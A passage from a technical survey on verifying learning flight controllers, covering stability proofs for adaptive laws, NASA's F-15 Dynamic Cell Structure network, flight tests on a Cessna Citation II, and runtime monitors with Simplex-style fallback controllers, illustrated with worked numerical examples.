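where the designer chooses $\nu$. If the gain starts below $1/\nu$, it can never exceed it, however large $\gamma$ is. With $\nu = 0.25$ the limit is 4, and any stable frozen gain up to 4 tolerates a delay of at least 0.34 seconds. A constant disturbance of 1, which made the gain drift forever under the plain law, now makes it approach 4 while the state settles at 0.33.

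Unlike sigma-modification, this leak stops when the state reaches zero, so the controller keeps its gain in calm flight. As with projection, the drawback is that damage may require a gain above the limit.

Nguyen's hybrid controller uses two learners. The first estimates how the damaged aircraft responds and corrects the controller's model, and the second removes the remaining error. Because the first reduces the error, the second can learn more slowly. Nguyen reports good results in simulations of a damaged transport aircraft and in a simulator with a pilot.

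The hybrid design has a proof of ultimate boundedness, but the proof has the same omission as the one-gain example. In its formulas, raising the learning rate can only tighten the bound on the error. Nguyen warns that higher learning rates also reduce robustness, which the theorem doesn't account for, so an engineer who chose the rate from the theorem alone would set it too high.

### Formal verification of an adaptive loop

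Tiwari used a solver to prove properties of a neural adaptive flight controller similar to the F-15's. The method fixes the general form of a Lyapunov function and lets the solver look for coefficients that make the proof work. For one rotation axis, let $e$ be the error in the rotation rate, $z$ its accumulated total over time, and $d$ the difference between the network's output and the true effect of the damage. The loop and the proposed function are

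$$\frac{de}{dt} = -K_p e - K_i z + d, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = e, \qquad V = e^2 + b z^2$$

The solver returned $b = 10$. The main result is that if $d^2$ never exceeds 1, then $e^2$ always returns to 1 or less, whatever the damage or initial weights.

A short calculation checks the certificate:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2K_p e^2 + 2(b - K_i)\,e z + 2 e d$$

The middle term can be arbitrarily large and positive unless $b$ equals $K_i$. The paper's printed gains set $K_i$ to 12.25, 6.25 and 4 for the three axes, so $b = 10$ works for none of them. The theorem still holds, because setting $b = K_i$ on each axis makes $V$ fall whenever $|e|$ exceeds $|d|/K_p$, which is at most 0.35. The mistake probably came from rounded or different gains. It was easy to find because the method produces an explicit certificate that anyone can check.

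The result guarantees that the error always returns within the limit, but the error can exceed it again between returns. More importantly, the assumption about $d$ requires the network to match the damage closely, and whether it can do so is much of what an assessor wants to know. Tiwari also proved that the weights stay bounded, but only if the damage and the network's basis functions are constant. Tiwari rightly calls this a strong assumption, since those functions depend on the aircraft's motion and commands. The model also has no delay in the loop.

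The analysis was probably more useful for finding a design flaw. One version of the controller estimated the damaged aircraft's behaviour with recursive least squares, a standard method that updates an estimate with each new measurement. Tiwari showed that the estimate never converges if every input is perpendicular to the list of true parameters, because the measurements then contain no information about the error. When the inputs fluctuated randomly by 0.1 percent, the estimate was still 10 percent wrong after 10,000 updates. The flight-control model operated close to this worst case, and multiplying the data by a large constant made the estimates converge much faster.

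### Learning flights on a business jet

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent flight test on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes. The controller had no prior model of the aircraft. For the first 20 seconds of a typical trial, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and estimated how the aircraft responded. It then learned to follow commanded pitch or roll rates by reducing a running measure of tracking error and control effort.

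The team made 36 trials in three campaigns, at altitudes between 2,000 and 3,650 metres:

| Campaign | Trials | Judged unsuccessful | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Two learned model parameters with the wrong sign, one oscillated in roll, and one drifted from level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | The initial learning phase was too short |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Both involved extending the flaps to 40 degrees and retracting them during learning |

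After the first campaign, the controller gave similar results in repeated trials and coped with the landing gear down. It also kept tracking while the crew extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them. This is good evidence that a controller can learn to fly a real jet in about a minute in calm, ordinary conditions. The wrong-sign failures are worrying because a controller that gets the direction of its effect backwards pushes the aircraft away from the commanded motion.

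Before the flights, the team relied on simulation to verify the controller. A search program looked for the combination of errors in the aircraft model that degraded tracking the most, and the engineers then retuned the learner for that case. The search allowed errors of 3 to 10 percent in quantities such as inertia and control effectiveness, which is sensible for an intact aircraft but far smaller than the changes serious damage would cause. The team had also planned to test the flight software against a real-time aircraft model, but skipped that step because the model wasn't available in the required form.

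Konatala and colleagues tested many models instead of offering a stability proof, and cite the limited theory of stability margins for adaptive control as a reason. In their list of requirements, they mark turbulence, engine failure and handling qualities as untested. The flap changes were the closest the trials came to sudden damage, and the controller failed both times the crew moved the flaps all the way to 40 degrees while it was learning.

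## Networks that learn online without a teacher

An unsupervised learner has no tracking error to include in $V$. Its designers can still look for a $V$ that decreases, but that $V$ will measure how closely the network fits its data, and a network can fit its data perfectly while the aircraft flies badly. The DCS in NASA's first-generation F-15 system is a useful test case because researchers tried to prove that this kind of learning is stable.

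### How a Dynamic Cell Structure learns

Bruske and Sommer (1995), in *Dynamic Cell Structures*, describe a network made of nodes and edges. Each node is a point in the same space as the data, and an edge between two nodes records that they represent neighbouring parts of that space. The unsupervised version starts with two connected nodes. For each new data point $v$, the algorithm does the following:

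1. It finds the node nearest to $v$ and the second nearest.
2. It strengthens the edge between these two nodes, or creates one. It multiplies the strength of every other edge by a number $\alpha$ slightly below 1, and prunes any edge whose strength has fallen below a threshold $\theta$.
3. It moves the nearest node a fraction $\varepsilon_B$ of the way towards $v$, and moves that node's neighbours (the nodes that share an edge with it) by a fraction $\varepsilon_N$, usually a much smaller one.
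4. It adds the squared distance between $v$ and the nearest node to a running error total for that node.

After a set number of data points, the algorithm inserts a new node. It finds the node with the largest total error, then that node's neighbour with the largest total error, and places the new node between them. It connects the new node to both and removes the edge between those two.

Suppose the nodes are single numbers at 2, 6 and 20, with an edge between 2 and 6, and the next data point is 5. With $\varepsilon_B = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.01$, the winner moves from 6 to 5.9 and its neighbour moves from 2 to 2.03. The node at 20 has no edge to the winner, so it does not move. The winner's error total rises by 0.81.

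For training on a stored data set, Bruske and Sommer recommend $\alpha = \theta^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of data points. An edge of strength 1 then lasts for one pass through the data if no data point renews it. With $\theta = 0.1$ and 200 points, $\alpha$ is about 0.9885. A network learning in flight has no fixed data set, so $\alpha$ determines how long it keeps a record that two regions are adjacent. At 20 data points per second, the same value would erase an unused edge after ten seconds.

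The usual measure of fit is the quantisation error, which is the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest node:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \lVert v - w_{\text{nearest}(v)}\rVert^2$$

In one of Bruske and Sommer's tests, 2,000 points filled three squares, two of them joined by a line. With 33 nodes, the quantisation error was 3 percent of its value with three nodes. The algorithm was given no description of the data's shape, but its edges formed a mesh inside each square and a single chain along the line, and none connected the isolated square to the other two.

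Mackall and colleagues report that NASA's version differed by receiving data in blocks and performing several learning iterations on each. It also never allocated extra memory while running, which suggests that the designers fixed a maximum number of nodes beforehand.

### How far the F-15's network was unsupervised

*An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, 2004) describes the data for one of the system's five DCS networks. Each data point consists of four sensor readings and three coefficient errors, which are the corrections that the DCS stores. The paper names only three of the four sensor readings (Mach number, angle of attack and altitude).

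The update rule moves all seven numbers in a node towards the new data point. For a stored correction $c$ and a newly measured correction $\hat c$, it does this:

$$c \;\leftarrow\; c + \varepsilon_B\,(\hat c - c)$$

If the node holds a correction of 0.20 and the identification algorithm outputs 0.30, the stored value moves to 0.21. A supervised learner with 0.30 as its target could make the same change.

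Bruske and Sommer also describe a supervised DCS, which stores each node's output separately from its position, so the output plays no part in choosing the nearest node. It uses a "teaching output" to correct the outputs of the winner and its neighbours, and can insert new nodes where the output error is worst. The unsupervised version treats flight conditions and corrections alike, as coordinates of one point, and inserts nodes where the overall fit is worst.

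The F-15's DCS could not check the corrections it copied, and it received no measurement of whether they made the aircraft fly better. For certification, the lack of that measurement probably matters more than whether the learning counts as supervised, because an assessor needs evidence of how well the aircraft flies.

### The stability theorem and its fixed data

In 2003, researchers at West Virginia University proved that the DCS is globally asymptotically stable while it learns from a fixed data manifold. A data manifold is the shape the data form in their space, such as the three squares and the line in Bruske and Sommer's test. For data whose shape changes, they offered no theorem but proposed a program that monitors the learning in flight.

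One of them, Yerramalla, extended the approach to two other types of network, Sigma-Pi and Adaline, in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (2005). As before, the proofs apply to stationary data, and monitors check stability when the data vary with time.

Fuller, Yerramalla and Cukic (2006) describe the general method in *Stability properties of neural networks*: define an error measure for the network, then construct a Lyapunov function from it. Yerramalla, Cukic and Fuller (2003) apply Lyapunov analysis to the quantisation error in *Lyapunov Stability Analysis of the Quantization Error for DCS Neural Networks*. Liu and colleagues use four related functions, which they describe only in general terms. These functions compare distances within the network with distances in the data, and together they cover the movement of nodes and the strengthening of edges.

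A DCS with a single node shows how such a proof works. Let the node be at $w$, and let it move a tenth of the way towards the data point $x$ at each step:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + 0.1\,(x - w_k)$$

If $x$ never changes, the error $e = x - w$ shrinks by 10 percent per step. Take $V = e^2$, which is the quantisation error for this one-point data set. Then

$$\Delta V = (0.9e)^2 - e^2 = -0.19\,e^2$$

so the squared error shrinks by 19 percent per step, from any starting point. If $x = 10$ and the node starts at 0, the error goes 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and drops below 1 on the 22nd step. This is global asymptotic stability in the full sense.

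The claim of global asymptotic stability needs more care even with two nodes. If the data are 0 and 1, the fit is perfect with the nodes at 0 and 1 and also if they swap places, so neither arrangement can attract every starting state. Liu and colleagues avoid this by defining global asymptotic stability as $V$ approaching zero from every starting state. Their definition concerns the size of the error, so it doesn't matter which node ends up where.

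Even this weaker property fails for the basic algorithm with constant steps if $V$ is the quantisation error. Suppose the data points 2 and 5 are presented alternately, and the two nodes are at 2 and 5, so that $V$ is zero. When the next data point is 5, the node at 5 stays there, but its neighbour moves from 2 to 2.03 and $V$ rises. In the long run the nodes hover around 2.27 and 4.73, where each node's moves towards the two data points cancel out. A proof that the error goes to zero therefore needs another condition, such as neighbour steps that shrink over time, or a different $V$.

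### Data that keep moving

An aircraft rarely supplies the fixed data that the theorem requires. Speed, altitude and angle of attack change during ordinary flight, and damage changes the corrections as well. Suppose that $x$ in the one-node example rises by 0.5 after every step. The error then follows

$$e_{k+1} = 0.9\,e_k + 0.5$$

which settles at 5 and never vanishes. A node that starts with no error falls behind by 0.5, 0.95, 1.36 and so on, while $V$ climbs from 0 towards 25. The learning rule is the same one that had a proof of global asymptotic stability, but the system no longer has an equilibrium at zero error.

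A weaker guarantee survives. If the data move by at most $d$ per step and the node moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards them, the error eventually enters a band of size $d/\varepsilon$, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. This is ultimate boundedness again, and to use it an engineer has to know a limit on $d$. A larger $\varepsilon$ narrows the band but lets more sensor noise through. If each reading has independent noise, the choice looks like this:

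| Fraction moved per step | Error with a drift of 0.5 per step | Noise in $w$, as a share of the noise in the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 58% |
| $1/t$ at step $t$ | grows by 0.25 per step, without limit | falls towards zero |

Mackall and colleagues suggest the last of these as a plausible choice for self-organising networks. With this step size, the node is the average of all the data so far, which is ideal if the data come from a fixed source. If the data drift, the node is about 50 behind after 200 steps. The step size that makes convergence easiest to prove on fixed data is therefore the worst in the table for an aircraft whose condition is changing.

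A sudden failure is a jump, not a drift. Yerramalla derived a way to predict how many learning cycles the network needs to return to a stable state after a disturbance of a given size. In the one-node example, the number of steps needed to reduce an error from $A$ to $B$ is

$$\frac{\ln(A/B)}{-\ln 0.9}$$

which gives 44 steps, rounded up, to bring an error of 10 down to 0.1. The formula assumes that the data stay still after the jump. A damaged aircraft whose pilot is manoeuvring to recover will probably not oblige.

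Liu and colleagues report other problems with data gathered in operation. The data can arrive at uneven rates, be nearly uniform, or contain abrupt breaks. In experiments, the network had difficulty learning from such data and its performance deteriorated.

If the network's output reaches the controller, the network also affects the data it learns from next, which can keep it from converging. Suppose that using the stored correction $w$ changes the aircraft's motion so that the next measured correction is $1.5w$. The node moves a tenth of the way from $w$ to $1.5w$, so both the stored correction and the error grow by 5 percent per step. The same node would converge to any fixed target. The 2003 flights avoided this risk because the DCS only recorded its corrections.

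### Converging on the wrong answer

Even if the data stay fixed and learning converges perfectly, the network may have learned something false. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor reads 20 percent too high on an undamaged aircraft. To find how strongly the nose pitches per degree of angle, the identification algorithm divides the pitching moment by the measured angle. The measured angle is too large, so the estimated coefficient is about 17 percent too small. The DCS stores a correction of −17 percent, its error goes to zero, and every condition of the stability theorem holds.

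The DCS would have to learn the same correction if real damage weakened the same coefficient by 17 percent. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, say that the network accounts for discrepancies due either to a change in the aircraft or to sensor noise and failure. Accounting for sensor failure this way is risky, since the right response to a broken sensor is usually to stop trusting it. Yerramalla calls stability a "heuristic measure of correctness", which seems fair, because failure to converge is a good reason to suspect the learned values but convergence is weak evidence that they are right.

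A controller might still cope with a faulty sensor. In *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Jorgensen (1997) ran simulated tests of an F-15 controller with a DCS that included a soft sensor failure, a locked stabilator and turbulence, and described the combined system as robust. These tests are evidence about the aircraft's behaviour, which the convergence proof doesn't address.

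A bad sensor can also corrupt learning driven by tracking error. But when the sensors are accurate, a shrinking tracking error means that the aircraft is following its target motion more closely. A shrinking quantisation error still means only that the nodes are closer to the data, and the measure of closeness depends on the units.

For example, suppose the network has stored one correction at Mach 0.5 and 20,000 feet and another at Mach 1.2 and 20,200 feet, and the aircraft is now at Mach 0.5 and 20,150 feet. Measured in feet, the altitude differences are 150 and 50, which are much larger than any difference in Mach number, so the network retrieves the supersonic correction for a subsonic aircraft. If altitude is in thousands of feet, the distances are 0.15 and about 0.70, and the network retrieves the subsonic correction. Engineers normally rescale inputs to avoid such mistakes, but they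 can't use a stability theorem to check whether the scale is sensible. Judging that requires knowing which flight conditions need similar corrections, and that knowledge is a kind of teacher signal.

### A state that changes size

The usual Lyapunov argument applies to a state with a fixed number of variables. A DCS with 33 nodes and seven numbers per node has 231 position variables, plus the strengths of its edges. Inserting one node increases the number of position variables to 238. A $V$ defined for the original variables has no value for the new state, so we can't tell whether $V$ rose or fell.

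The quantisation error largely solves this, because its formula works for any number of nodes. Inserting a node can't immediately raise the error, because the old nodes stay in place and no data point ends up further from its nearest node. Pruning an edge doesn't immediately change the error, although it affects which nodes will move later.

A network's output can jump even as its quantisation error falls. Suppose a network has nodes at 0 and 10 and returns the position of the nearest one. For an input of 4 it returns 0. If the algorithm then inserts a node at 5, the output for the same input jumps to 5, which is closer to the input. In a flight controller, such a jump in a coefficient could jerk the control surfaces. The output also jumps when the input crosses a border between nodes, even if no node is inserted, and Mackall and colleagues advise engineers to check points near the borders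 with particular care.

Each insertion also changes the arrangement that the network would settle into, so the network can begin to converge only after the last insertion. If the designers cap the number of nodes, insertions must eventually end, but a network that has used all its nodes can represent new flight conditions only by moving nodes away from earlier conditions.

### Self-organising rules with no energy function

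One way to obtain a Lyapunov function is to show that learning decreases an energy function, a single quantity that depends on all the weights. Supervised training usually works this way, because designers choose an error function first and derive the weight changes from its gradient. Kohonen instead wrote down the weight changes directly, so it is not obvious that they decrease any energy function.

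Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992), in *Self-organizing maps*, proved that in general there is none. Their result covers nodes arranged in a one-dimensional chain, with inputs drawn evenly from the whole interval between 0 and 1. Nodes move less the further they are along the chain from the winner. If $F_i$ is the average change in node $i$'s weight, an energy function $E$ would have to satisfy

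$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i} \qquad\text{for every node } i$$

and no such $E$ exists in general. Multiplying all the $F_i$ by a common factor that depends on the weights doesn't help.

The reason is that the borders between nodes move as the nodes do. Take a chain of three nodes at 0, 1 and 3, and an input at 2, halfway between the second and third nodes. Suppose the winner's neighbours move half as strongly as the winner. The error the rule is meant to reduce is then the winner's squared distance plus half the squared distance of each neighbour. If the second node wins, this is $1 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 3.5$. If the third wins, it is $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. A tiny movement of the border can therefore change the error for this input by 2, and Kohonen's rule does not account for that change. When only the winner moves, the two errors at a border are equal, so the problem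 disappears.

Heskes and Kappen (1993), in *Error potentials for self-organization*, restore the energy function by choosing the node with the smallest combined error as the winner, instead of the node at the smallest distance. For an input at 1.9 in the same example, the second node is nearer, but its combined error is 3.22 and the third node's is 1.62, so the third node wins. The update is the same as Kohonen's, but choosing the winner takes some extra arithmetic at every step. They prove that, for rules of this general form, an energy function exists only if the error used to choose the winner also determines the update.

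Kohonen tried another repair that keeps the original winner but adds small terms to the update. Erwin and colleagues report that, for a neighbourhood in which only adjacent nodes move, the modified update follows an energy function more closely.

An energy function still doesn't guarantee a good map. Heskes and Kappen studied three nodes on the interval from 0 to 1 and found that, when the neighbours interact weakly, the energy has six minima. Two are ordered chains, and the other four are chains with a kink, in which the nodes are out of order. Learning can settle in a kinked chain even though the energy has decreased throughout. Above an interaction strength of about 0.082, only the two ordered minima remain.

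For stability proofs, the missing energy function is less damaging than it sounds. A Lyapunov function only has to fall, and the motion doesn't have to follow its slope. The system

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - y$$

spirals into zero and has no energy function in the sense above, yet $V = x^2 + y^2$ falls at the rate $2V$. Erwin and colleagues even prove, by a different method, that their chain reaches a correctly ordered arrangement in finite time with probability one. They doubt that a strict proof of this kind is possible in higher dimensions, where a map can leave an ordered arrangement again.

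The theorem also depends on inputs that fill a continuous range. Helge Ritter showed in 1988 that Kohonen's rule does have an energy function when the inputs are a finite set of points. NASA's DCS is closer to this case because it learned repeatedly from blocks of stored data, although its neighbourhoods change whenever an edge appears or disappears. So the theorem doesn't contradict the 2003 stability result, but it does mean that a proof for a self-organising network can't assume that learning is gradient descent on an error function.

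### Streaming clustering and test-time adaptation

Streaming clustering, which groups data as they arrive without storing them all, is closely related to the DCS. A cluster centre that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new member lags behind drifting data exactly as the single node does. Methods that create new clusters also have a state that changes size.

Moving data also causes forgetting. Suppose a two-node DCS has nodes at 0 and 4, and the aircraft then spends 100 steps in a condition where every data point is 10. The node at 4 moves almost all the way to 10. The node at 0 never wins, but as a neighbour it moves 1 percent of the remaining distance at each step and ends up at 6.3. The error on the current data falls throughout, but the network loses its representation of conditions near 0. This would be a serious failure for the F-15's DCS, which was meant to retrieve corrections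 when the aircraft returned to earlier conditions.

*Neuro-mimetic Task-free Unsupervised Online Learning with Continual Self-Organizing Maps* (2024) found that a classical self-organising map trained on streams of changing patterns suffered substantial interference of this kind on every benchmark tested. A modified map, which uses specialised decay in its updates and accounts for the running variance of the data when choosing the winning unit, forgot significantly less. These experimental results don't give a bound on how much the map can forget.

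Test-time adaptation starts with an ordinary trained network and continues to adjust some of its weights on unlabelled inputs during use. A common approach is to make the network's predictions more confident. Designers do this by reducing the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which for two classes is

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the first class. Because the updates follow the slope of $H$, this method has an energy function by design, at least on a fixed batch of inputs. It usually keeps the same number of weights as well. But without a teacher, lower entropy doesn't mean fewer mistakes.

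Suppose a network classifies two inputs correctly. It gives A, which belongs to the first class, a probability of 88 percent of being in that class, and gives B, which belongs to the second, a probability of 27 percent. Adaptation can change only one weight, an offset added to the network's score for both inputs. Small steps down the slope of the total entropy then raise the offset steadily:

| Offset | Probability that A is in the first class | Probability that B is in the first class | Total entropy |
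|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 27% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 99% | 88% | 0.41 |

The entropy falls throughout learning, so it would qualify as a Lyapunov function, yet the network ends up putting everything in one class, which researchers call collapse. This happens here because A starts out slightly more influential than B, and the inputs contain no evidence that B's new label is wrong.

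A designer can add a term that rewards the network for using both classes equally often. This prevents the collapse in the table, but it assumes that both classes are equally common. If the network receives inputs from only one class for a long time, the term will push it to misclassify some of them.

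## Monitoring a learning network while it runs

If no advance proof covers the data a learning network will encounter, engineers can monitor the network while it runs. A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the system and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* describes checks on the data entering the network, the learning process and the network's output. The paper is one of the West Virginia University studies, partly funded by NASA, that followed the 2003 stability theorem for the DCS.

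### Data entering the learner

Nobody can list every failure in advance, so an input check can't rely on examples of failures. Liu and colleagues used a one-class method, support vector data description, which needs only examples of normal flight. Its simplest form finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal data points, and any new point outside the sphere counts as novel. If the normal readings are 2, 4 and 6, the sphere is an interval with centre 4 and radius 2, so 5 is normal and 7 is novel.

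Flight data rarely fill a sphere. The method therefore replaces plain distance with a measure of similarity, $K(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/s^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and almost 0 for distant ones. A new point $z$ is normal if

$$1 - 2\sum_i \alpha_i K(z,x_i) + \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j) \;\le\; R^2$$

Here the $x_i$ are the normal points, and fitting the boundary sets the radius $R$ and the weights $\alpha_i$. The weights add up to 1 and are zero except for points on the boundary.

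An engineer's choice of the width $s$ determines whether points between two normal flight conditions also count as normal. Suppose the only normal points are 0 and 10, so that each has a weight of 0.5. With $s = 1$, $R^2$ is 0.5 and the left-hand side for the point 5 is 1.5, so 5 is novel. With $s = 10$, $R^2$ is 0.32 and the left-hand side is 0.13, so 5 is normal.

Liu and colleagues fitted their boundary to 800 points from a single 40-second simulation of normal flight. They tested it on two ten-second runs, sampled at 20 frames per second, with a failure five seconds into each. In one run the left stabilator stuck at +3 degrees, and in the other the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty measure was highest after the failure in both runs. The data for the damaged aileron lay further outside the boundary, as one would expect from the more serious failure.

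This result shows that the method can separate two sudden failures from one stretch of normal flight. It gives little evidence about false alarms, because 40 seconds is a tiny sample of normal flight. Speed and altitude are among the inputs, so a healthy aircraft at another altitude might well fall outside the boundary too.

An input filter also can't simply block all novel data, because data from a damaged aircraft are novel and the network is there to learn from them. *Monitoring techniques* uses the duration and degree of the novelty to tell brief disturbances from real failures. The filter keeps brief disturbances out of the DCS and lets persistent changes through. That is sensible, but the filter has to wait before it can tell the two apart.

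### How the learning behaves

Liu and colleagues' second check tracks the current values of their four Lyapunov-like functions, which compare distances within the DCS with distances in the data. A rise in these values indicates that the network has stopped fitting its data. An engineer can read four curves instead of several dozen graphs, one for each dimension of the data.

In the same two simulations, the curves had their first large spikes at frame 100, when the failure occurred. They fell back close to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, with the stuck stabilator, and took longer with the damaged aileron. Liu and colleagues say that confidence in the network's output drops drastically during this period. They leave it to an engineer to judge whether the recovery is fast enough for the aircraft.

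The immediate spikes are encouraging, but both failures were abrupt, and a slow deterioration may produce no spike. In the earlier example of one node following drifting data, $V$ rose smoothly towards 25 and stayed there.

The return to zero doesn't show that the network learned the right correction. A node that moves a tenth of the way to its target each frame cuts its squared error by a factor of about 38,000 in 50 frames, even if the target comes from a faulty sensor.

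Reading curves by eye is also impractical in flight. *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) combines the monitors' outputs into a single degree of belief that learning is stable. It uses Murphy's rule from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence. The rule averages the monitors' outputs, then combines the average with itself once for each monitor after the first.

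A single combined number is easier to act on, but it can hide a warning. Suppose three monitors give a 90 percent belief in stability and the fourth gives 10 percent. The average is 70 percent, and combining four copies of that average gives 97 percent. Since each monitor detects a different kind of divergence, the fourth may be right. Keeping the separate alarms as well would be safer.

These monitors suit a network that learns from one new data point in every control cycle. *Monitoring techniques* reports that they don't work well if the network learns from a stored buffer of data. For that case, the paper uses a confidence measure for each output, called a validity index.

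### How uncertain the output is

NASA built a similar check for the second-generation F-15 network, which learns from tracking errors. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, describes software that calculates an error band around the network's output. The band should contain the true value with 95 percent probability. The calculation is Bayesian: it treats the right weights as uncertain and uses the training history to work out which values are plausible.

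They simulated three cases, with a pilot command 1.5 seconds into each. On the healthy aircraft, the network made a small correction, and the band widened during learning and then narrowed. In the other two cases, a control surface also stuck, at a different angle in each, and the corrections were larger and the bands much wider. One of these two cases was close to the limit of stability, and its output oscillated strongly inside a very wide band.

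Gupta, Guenther and colleagues found the same pattern when a canard (a small control surface ahead of the wing) failed in NASA's F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The band was narrow before the failure, widened just after it, and narrowed again as the network relearned.

The 95 percent figure depends on the statistical model, which assumes that errors are normally distributed around zero. A constant sensor error breaks that assumption. If a learner averages 100 readings whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the band extends about 0.04 either side of the average. If the sensor also reads 0.5 too high, the band stays just as narrow, but the true value is about 0.5 below the average, well outside the band.

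A narrow band also does not mean that the aircraft handles well. Gupta and colleagues assessed handling separately. With the network fully trained after damage, the effective delay in the pitch response was 0.026 seconds, compared with 0.005 on the healthy aircraft. The damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations die out, had fallen from 1.1 to 0.63.

### Handing control to a fallback

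An alarm helps only if something can act on it in time. In runtime assurance, a monitor lets the learning network control the system while the system is well inside a region from which a simpler, verified controller can recover. A switch gives control to the verified controller before the system leaves that region. Engineers often call this a Simplex architecture.

The small fixed network from the earlier examples can be the fallback for the plant $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$. Its region of attraction is $|x| < 5$. Suppose the learner can send any command between −1 and 1. Its worst command takes a positive state from $x$ to $1.2x + 1$, so the monitor can let it act only if $1.2|x| + 1 < 5$, which means $|x| < 3.33$. If the handover is late, the learner can send more bad commands in the meantime, and the limit has to be lower:

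| Extra steps before the fallback takes over | Learner may act while $\lvert x\rvert$ is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | no safe limit |

With three extra steps, a learner that starts at zero can reach 5.37 before the fallback acts.

The argument assumes nothing about the learner except the limit on its commands. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies the idea to a network that keeps learning in a real plant, and claims safety at every stage of learning, whether or not the learner converges. Repeated switching can't cause the growth that alternating between the matrices $A$ and $B$ did, because the state never leaves the interval. But a bad learner could keep driving the state out to nearly 5, with the fallback pulling it back each time, so the system could be safe in this sense but useless.

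A monitor that also checks the learner's proposed command can be less strict. At $x = 4.5$, a command of −1 leads to 4.4, which is safe, while a command of 0 leads to 5.4, which is outside the safe region. However, this monitor needs a plant model that is accurate right up to the edge of the region.

### What engineers have to certify instead

Runtime assurance requires certifying the monitor, the switch and the fallback instead of the learner. This is usually worthwhile because the fallback can have fixed weights and a limited task, so the methods for fixed control loops apply to it. However, a substantial amount still has to be proved.

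Two of them concern time: whether the monitor checks often enough, and whether the fallback restores safety within a fixed time. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) shows how to generate proofs of both automatically. In the example, the fallback takes 8 steps to bring the state from 4 to below 1.25, but 20 steps from 4.9 and 33 from 4.99. An engineer who needs recovery within ten steps therefore can't use the whole region of attraction.

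The monitor also depends on accurate sensors and an accurate plant model. If a sensor reads 1 too low, it reports a state of 4.3 as 3.3, the monitor lets the learner act, and the next state can be 6.16. If the plant's coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the fallback's region ends at 3.33 and the limit for the learner falls from 3.33 to 1.79.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback in advance, so even a neural network can be the fallback. The safety argument then depends on the checks, which have to finish in time on the flight computer.

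### Results with learners, drones and a fighter

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) tested runtime assurance on a four-legged robot that learned by reinforcement learning while it walked. Control switches to a model-based fallback when the robot leaves an inner region of the safe set. The buffer between that region and the edge of the safe set allows for delays in computing, communication and actuators. The fallback steers the robot back, and the learner trains on those recoveries as well as on its own experience.

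On the real robot, Mao and colleagues switched the fallback off in episodes 1 and 20 to test the learner alone. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of learning, the robot walked safely. With the fallback on, it stayed safe through kicks, side pushes and sudden loads of about 4 pounds on its back.

The measured comparison comes from a simulated course with uneven ground, obstacles and ice, after 4,500 training episodes:

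| Method | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-DRL | finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |
| Real-DRL's fallback alone | finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Neural Simplex | collided | 2 | – | – |
| Earlier runtime assurance | fell | 2 | – | – |

Learning cut both time and energy by nearly a fifth compared with the fallback alone. The table gives only one figure per method, so it doesn't show how much the results vary. Still, the two earlier schemes failed even though they also had fallbacks, which suggests that the quality of the fallback determined whether the system stayed upright.

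Real-DRL's fallback is better partly because, at each handover, it updates its physical model from the latest sensor data and solves for new control gains. An assessor would therefore have to examine a solver that redesigns the controller during operation. The proof assumes a known limit on the remaining model error, and another mechanism estimates that error and compensates if it exceeds the limit. The proof also starts from a state exactly on the trigger boundary, but a sampled state will usually be slightly past it, so the design needs some margin for one step of motion.

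Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify only the fallback behaviour used for recovery and leave the main controller unrestricted until the switch to the fallback. They prove that, after a switch anywhere inside a certified "tube" around a reference path, the distance to that path shrinks exponentially. In 20 simulated quadrotor flights past obstacles, the drone never crashed using their method. It reached the goal in 22.5 percent less time than with another safe method, which continuously blends in the fallback's commands. In seven of the flights, the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching there worked every time.

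A third method, a standard safety filter, crashed in all 20 flights. This is weaker evidence, because the filter assumed obstacles smaller than any of the real ones, while the recovery path allowed for their full possible size. Also, the main controller followed a fixed plan rather than learning. Berrueta and colleagues then tested the method on a full-scale racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from the limits of its grip.

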